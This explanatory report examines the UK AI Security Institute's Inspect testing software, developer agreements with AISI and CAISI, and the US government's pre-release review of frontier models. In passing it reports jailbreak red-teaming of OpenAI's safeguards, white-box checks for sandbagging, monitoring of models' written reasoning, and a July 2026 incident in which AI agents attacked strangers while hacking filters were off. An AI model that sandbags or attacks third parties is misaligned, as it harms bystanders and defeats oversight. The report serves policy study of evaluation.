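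Both accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in describing the work as a success. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI staff had deep access, including to non-public tools, but doesn't list the flaws or show whether the repairs worked. OpenAI also reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end of the work, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off many alarms. Those alarms would probably have got a real attacker banned, but this wasn't tested because OpenAI had switched off bans for AISI's accounts.

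The number of flaws is also hard to interpret because the institutes have privileges that a criminal lacks, such as reading the monitor's reasoning and seeing a filter's score after each attempt. Outsiders might have needed months to find some of the flaws, and safeguards could be fairly good and still draw a dozen reports from testers with this much help.

Neither company mentions Inspect in these accounts. By contrast, xAI reports in its system card that it used a test AISI co-built, but doesn't describe a repair that followed from the result. After the 30% score on AgentHarm, xAI released Grok 4.20 and wrote that it would continue to explore further protections, such as real-time monitoring. The number of companies that use a government's tools is therefore a poor estimate of how much that government has improved safety.

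### What the agreements commit companies to

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which covers public services and scientific research as well as security. In the security section, the company agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", carry out joint research, and share information about AI's abilities and effects, including signs that progress is speeding up.

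The memorandum lasts 36 months, is voluntary and has no legal force. It doesn't define "priority", so the company could arguably comply by giving AISI a model a month before release or on release day. It doesn't mention Inspect or any other software.

In Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) write that the company has worked with AISI on testing its most capable models since November 2023. The two now also plan to study how to monitor models' written reasoning, how models affect people's wellbeing, and how AI may affect the economy. For the economic research, experts will score simulated work tasks to help predict effects on jobs. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* names only the monitoring and economic work among its first topics. Isaac and Larter also write that the company is working with AISI on more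 robust evaluations, which could lead to shared tools but may not.

Fortune (2025) asked whether AISI could stay objective about the models of a company that was now its research partner. Isaac, who directs Google DeepMind's work on responsibility, didn't answer directly, but said that the research was separate from the companies' other dealings with AISI and concerned future questions, not current models. No money changes hands and the researchers will publish their results, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But AISI still needs the company's goodwill to see its models, and it could lose more by publishing a critical report now that its researchers also depend on the company's data for their papers.

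Microsoft announced agreements with both institutes in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the agreements include joint testing of its frontier models and safeguards. Microsoft will work with CAISI and the rest of NIST to develop methods for adversarial testing, including "shared frameworks, datasets, and workflows". This comes closer to promising common tools than anything in Google DeepMind's memorandum, but Microsoft could meet the commitment by contributing its own software, such as Vally.

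Microsoft and AISI will study how to test dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes the same topics. Neither announcement specifies how early AISI will receive a model or how long the partnership will last. Microsoft promises to use what it learns when designing and testing its products, and to share some of it. An outsider could check this later by looking for a method from the partnership in Microsoft's system cards.

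In September 2026, two other developers showed how little AISI can rely on voluntary access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) added that the decision caused concern inside the British government. Only selected American organisations could use the model at the time, but that can't fully explain the decision, because AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. Anthropic had also published results from AISI's cyber ranges in the system card for Opus 5.

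*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports on 25 September that AISI would not get new models from either company. Less than three weeks later, the UK's AI minister said that AISI would keep its pre-release access, following a hold by the White House (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

### Why silence is weak evidence

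A developer that doesn't mention Inspect may still use it every day. Suppose half of all frontier developers use it internally, and one in five of those would say so in a system card. Then 44% of the developers that don't mention it would still be users, so their silence would hardly change the estimate. If nine in ten users would mention it, only 9% of the silent developers would be users, and silence would be strong evidence that a developer doesn't use it.

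The first assumption seems closer to the truth. xAI must have used some software to run AgentHarm and its other tests, but its system card doesn't identify it. Readers rarely ask which software a company used, and the company gains little by telling them. AISI may not know whether a company uses Inspect, since companies can run it privately.

A company's omission of a particular test is more informative, because a score means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. In its section on malicious use of agents, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of 61 harmful coding requests and 85.7% of 112 harmful computer-use tasks, but it gives no AgentHarm score there. Anthropic may have run AgentHarm privately, or decided that its own sets were harder. Either way, readers cannot tell from the two companies' published results whether Claude or Grok refuses harmful agent tasks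 more often.

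## What speeds and slows adoption

Companies that don't name their test software also don't explain why they chose it. Most of the direct evidence about why organizations adopt a tool comes from outside evaluators such as Apollo Research, which switched to Inspect mainly to share work with partners. Frontier developers have less reason to switch.

### Savings, comparability and credibility

Free test software saves the most for firms that have none of their own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect Inspect to cut costs significantly for new assurance firms if it becomes the industry standard. For example, if a new firm would need 12 months of an engineer's time to write its own test software but only one month to learn Inspect, using Inspect would save it 11 months of work before its first contract.

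A developer with working software might spend three engineer-months a year maintaining it. If switching to Inspect takes eight engineer-months and keeping up with new releases takes one a year, the developer saves two a year and breaks even after four years. A manager with a model to release next month would probably keep the old software.

Being able to compare models also matters more to auditors than to developers. An auditor with five clients can run the same test on all five models and read the logs in one program. A developer benefits from a comparison if its model does well, but a developer that expects its model to come last has a reason to prefer a test that nobody else runs.

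A developer may still want outsiders to believe its results. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that frontier developers increasingly use outside evaluations to persuade governments and others that a model is safe enough to release. Using a government's software adds little credibility if nobody can check the work. If the company with the coding model reports that its agent captured 12 of 40 flags in Inspect, a sceptical customer would need the logs to see which prompts the testers used and how many tokens they allowed.

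### What European and Californian rules require

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code doesn't explain what "appropriate" means in practice. Access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes".

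California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. As Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, the law leaves frontier developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. Developers covered by the law publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have since drawn on SB 53 for similar frameworks.

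Neither the code nor SB 53 seems to name Inspect or any other test software. Both let the company choose its tools, so a developer can comply using its in-house system. If a Californian official wanted to see how an agent's hacking ability had been tested, a developer using Inspect could hand over a log that another team can open and rescore. A developer using private software might have to supply the software too. This makes a shared tool more attractive only if officials ask for that much detail, and California still has to settle how detailed the frameworks should be.

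Lawmakers have a good reason not to name a specific tool in legislation. Inspect had eleven releases in less than four weeks in October 2026, some of which fixed scoring faults. A law that required a particular version could force companies to keep using a faulty one.

### Reasons to keep testing in-house

Protecting secrets is a weak reason for a company to refuse the software, because Inspect can run on the company's own machines and reach an unreleased model through a private connector. It is a stronger reason to withhold logs, which contain full conversations, and to limit what outsiders see. For example, Charnock and colleagues write that an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words could use them to work out details of the model's size and design. Evaluators who work for several developers might also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

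Tests lose much more value from being published than the software that runs them does. Public questions can end up in a model's training data and make its results unreliable, but this doesn't affect the program that sends the questions and records the answers. A company worried about this can therefore run private questions in Inspect.

Developers also write their own standards. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes guidance on testing and safeguards. Developers can more easily follow guidance that their own engineers helped write, and it may leave them more freedom. For instance, AISI's researchers advise developers to keep the most fragile monitoring signals out of training, while the Forum leaves open training on written reasoning. An auditor who checked a company only against the Forum's brief might accept a practice that AISI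 advises against.

A newer agreement could create more work for auditors. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Under its main terms, each company will set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee to examine the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, though it raises the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

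Auditors who serve several of the six companies would have good reason to use the same tools for all of them. But an auditor of internal controls might check only that a hacking test took place and that the right manager saw the result, which would not require using Inspect.

### What evaluators need besides good tools

An auditor can install Inspect in minutes and still be unable to test the coding model properly. Charnock and colleagues separate three things that evaluators need from developers: access to the model, information about it, and time. They propose three levels of access, and match each level to one of the European code's phrases:

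| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Phrase in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | *Black-box*: send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models that pose little risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | *Grey-box*: also see some internals, such as word probabilities | Substantial | Releases with a large jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
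| AL3 | *White-box*: see all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result | "More innovative" |

The match is their own reading of the code, and they expect the standards to change over time.

Without access before release, the auditor can test only the public version of the coding model. Its safeguards may refuse many of the hacking challenges, and usage limits may allow only 60 of the 240 planned attempts. Any alarming result also comes too late to affect the release. Black-box access before release solves the timing problem, and the company can provide a version with the safeguards off. If the agent still fails, white-box access would let the auditor look for signs of sandbagging in the model's activations, or retrain the model briefly to see whether a hidden skill appears.

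Information from the company helps an auditor interpret a score. If the auditor's agent succeeds in 35% of attempts and the auditor knows that the company's own testers got 60%, the obvious next step is to look for a broken tool or a poor prompt. Without the company's figure, the auditor might publish 35% and make the model look much less capable than it is.

Auditors often have very little time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. If running a set of tests takes two working days and reading the transcripts takes another, an auditor can complete one round in five working days but six in 20, which leaves time to repair tools, improve prompts and write new tests for what the first round reveals.

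Developers worry that outsiders will leak secrets and take up their staff's time. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions that other industries use, including temporary accounts, reading rooms on company premises, and a single staff member to handle all the evaluator's requests. Researchers are also developing ways to examine a model without seeing its secrets, but these methods need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale. Shared tools and standards would save some staff time, because a developer could prepare the same connector and procedure for all evaluators.

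Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably deal with both worries. Their case is stronger for documents than for models. Companies in other industries already show auditors confidential papers, but a version of the coding model without safeguards could help someone attack a network. They also infer that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, because companies have volunteered for assessments. That inference is weak, since the companies chose the terms and might refuse deeper access. AISI's incident in July 2026, in which agents attacked strangers while the developers' hacking filters were off, may have made developers more cautious. Anthropic later restricted access further by requiring external evaluations to run with its blocking filters on.

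### Early access for the American government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework for testing new models. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides after consulting other officials, and a classified benchmark of hacking ability helps set the threshold. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

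Participation soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first request to an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI complied, and on 8 July the government reportedly approved a broad launch.

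The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need the government's permission in practice. These two cases are evidence that companies face strong pressure, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, but they don't show that the government would block every model released without its approval. Developers also had some influence on the framework. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft. The White House accepted their request to let developers keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference.

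Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, is suing for information about it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so both pieces give the same critic's view.

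The framework makes little use of published tools. Companies and their auditors cannot download a classified benchmark and repeat the result, though officials may share their assessments with developers. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency in charge, while NIST, CAISI's parent body, has a consulting role. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing its reports.

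### The 17-day hold on AISI's access

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

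A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that AISI has long tested American models before release, unless American officials had always finished their own review first.

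The hold affected models that were already reaching customers. Kelly noted that two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Developers could again give AISI early access without falling out with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the gap between the two newspaper reports, and the request and its withdrawal may have happened on different dates. AISI's access to Anthropic's models had also lapsed earlier. On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release,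 the first such omission for an Anthropic model.

AISI had Inspect, its private tests and its staff throughout. It could still test released models and any model with downloadable files, but it couldn't use these resources to warn a developer about a model it hadn't received.

The reversal allows companies to share models but doesn't require them to. Delays could also recur under the American framework if AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners" who must wait. If the company with the coding model plans to release it in 40 days and American officials use their full 30 days first, AISI would have ten days left for testing. That is about seven working days instead of about 28. At three working days per round, AISI could complete two rounds instead of nine. The company could avoid this loss by postponing the release or, if American officials agreed, by giving both governments access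 at once.

### Should Inspect become an industry standard?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude from the episode that AISI can't count on privileged access and should develop other kinds of work. They want the government to support Inspect long enough for it to become the standard tool for public bodies, non-profits, assurance firms and AI companies. They also want AISI to help define what testers must be able to do before they assess AI in critical national infrastructure, such as power networks. The UK Accreditation Service, which accredits testing and certification bodies, could then certify the firms that qualify, giving buyers a list of suppliers.

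They expect British firms to benefit most, because these firms could hire people who already know Inspect and could work with the teams that improve it. They put the existing British assurance industry at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. Their plan would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and they acknowledge that AISI must avoid overstretching its technical staff.

One objection to voluntary tools is that governments could use them as an excuse not to regulate. A minister could cite widespread use of Inspect as progress while AISI still had no legal right to see a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of this right among the gaps in British law. A company can also use a government's test selectively, as xAI did when it ran AgentHarm without jailbreaks.

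Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that only legislation could compel companies to share models, and they don't offer Inspect as a replacement for it. Supporters of a gradual approach can add that regulators need reliable tests before they can enforce anything. Singer and colleagues describe the dilemma behind SB 53, which is that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. A critic could fairly answer that companies will gather evidence indefinitely unless lawmakers say what findings would lead them to act.

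Others worry that AISI is too close to the companies it tests. Fortune raised this concern about AISI's research partnership with Google DeepMind. A wider role could make the problem worse, because AISI would maintain the industry's software, help write the requirements for testers, and test developers' models while relying on those developers for access. A serious fault in Inspect could also cast doubt on AISI's results and those of every certified firm.

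Supporters can reply that the accreditation service, not AISI, would award the certificates, and that anyone can inspect the public code for faults. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also think AISI can be an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. Separate certification would help with the conflict of interest, but AISI would still depend on developers for models. The hold in September showed that it also depends on the American government.

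In the United States, the Center for American Progress makes almost the opposite complaint, that the voluntary framework gives the president too much power over companies because officials can put pressure on them under rules that outsiders cannot read. The administration's answer is in the order itself, which disclaims any compulsory licensing. The Center wants Congress to set out when the government may restrict a model and to let companies challenge the decision in court. Like the British critics, who want more government power, it wants the rules in public law.

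If Parliament gave AISI or certified firms a legal right to test unreleased models, developers would have a stronger reason to prepare one connector that all the testers could use. But certification should cover a firm's methods, not just its use of Inspect. The accreditation service could require firms to keep logs that another firm can reread and to confirm their most important results with a second program. A firm with better software of its own could then qualify too, and a fault in Inspect would be less likely to mislead every auditor at once.
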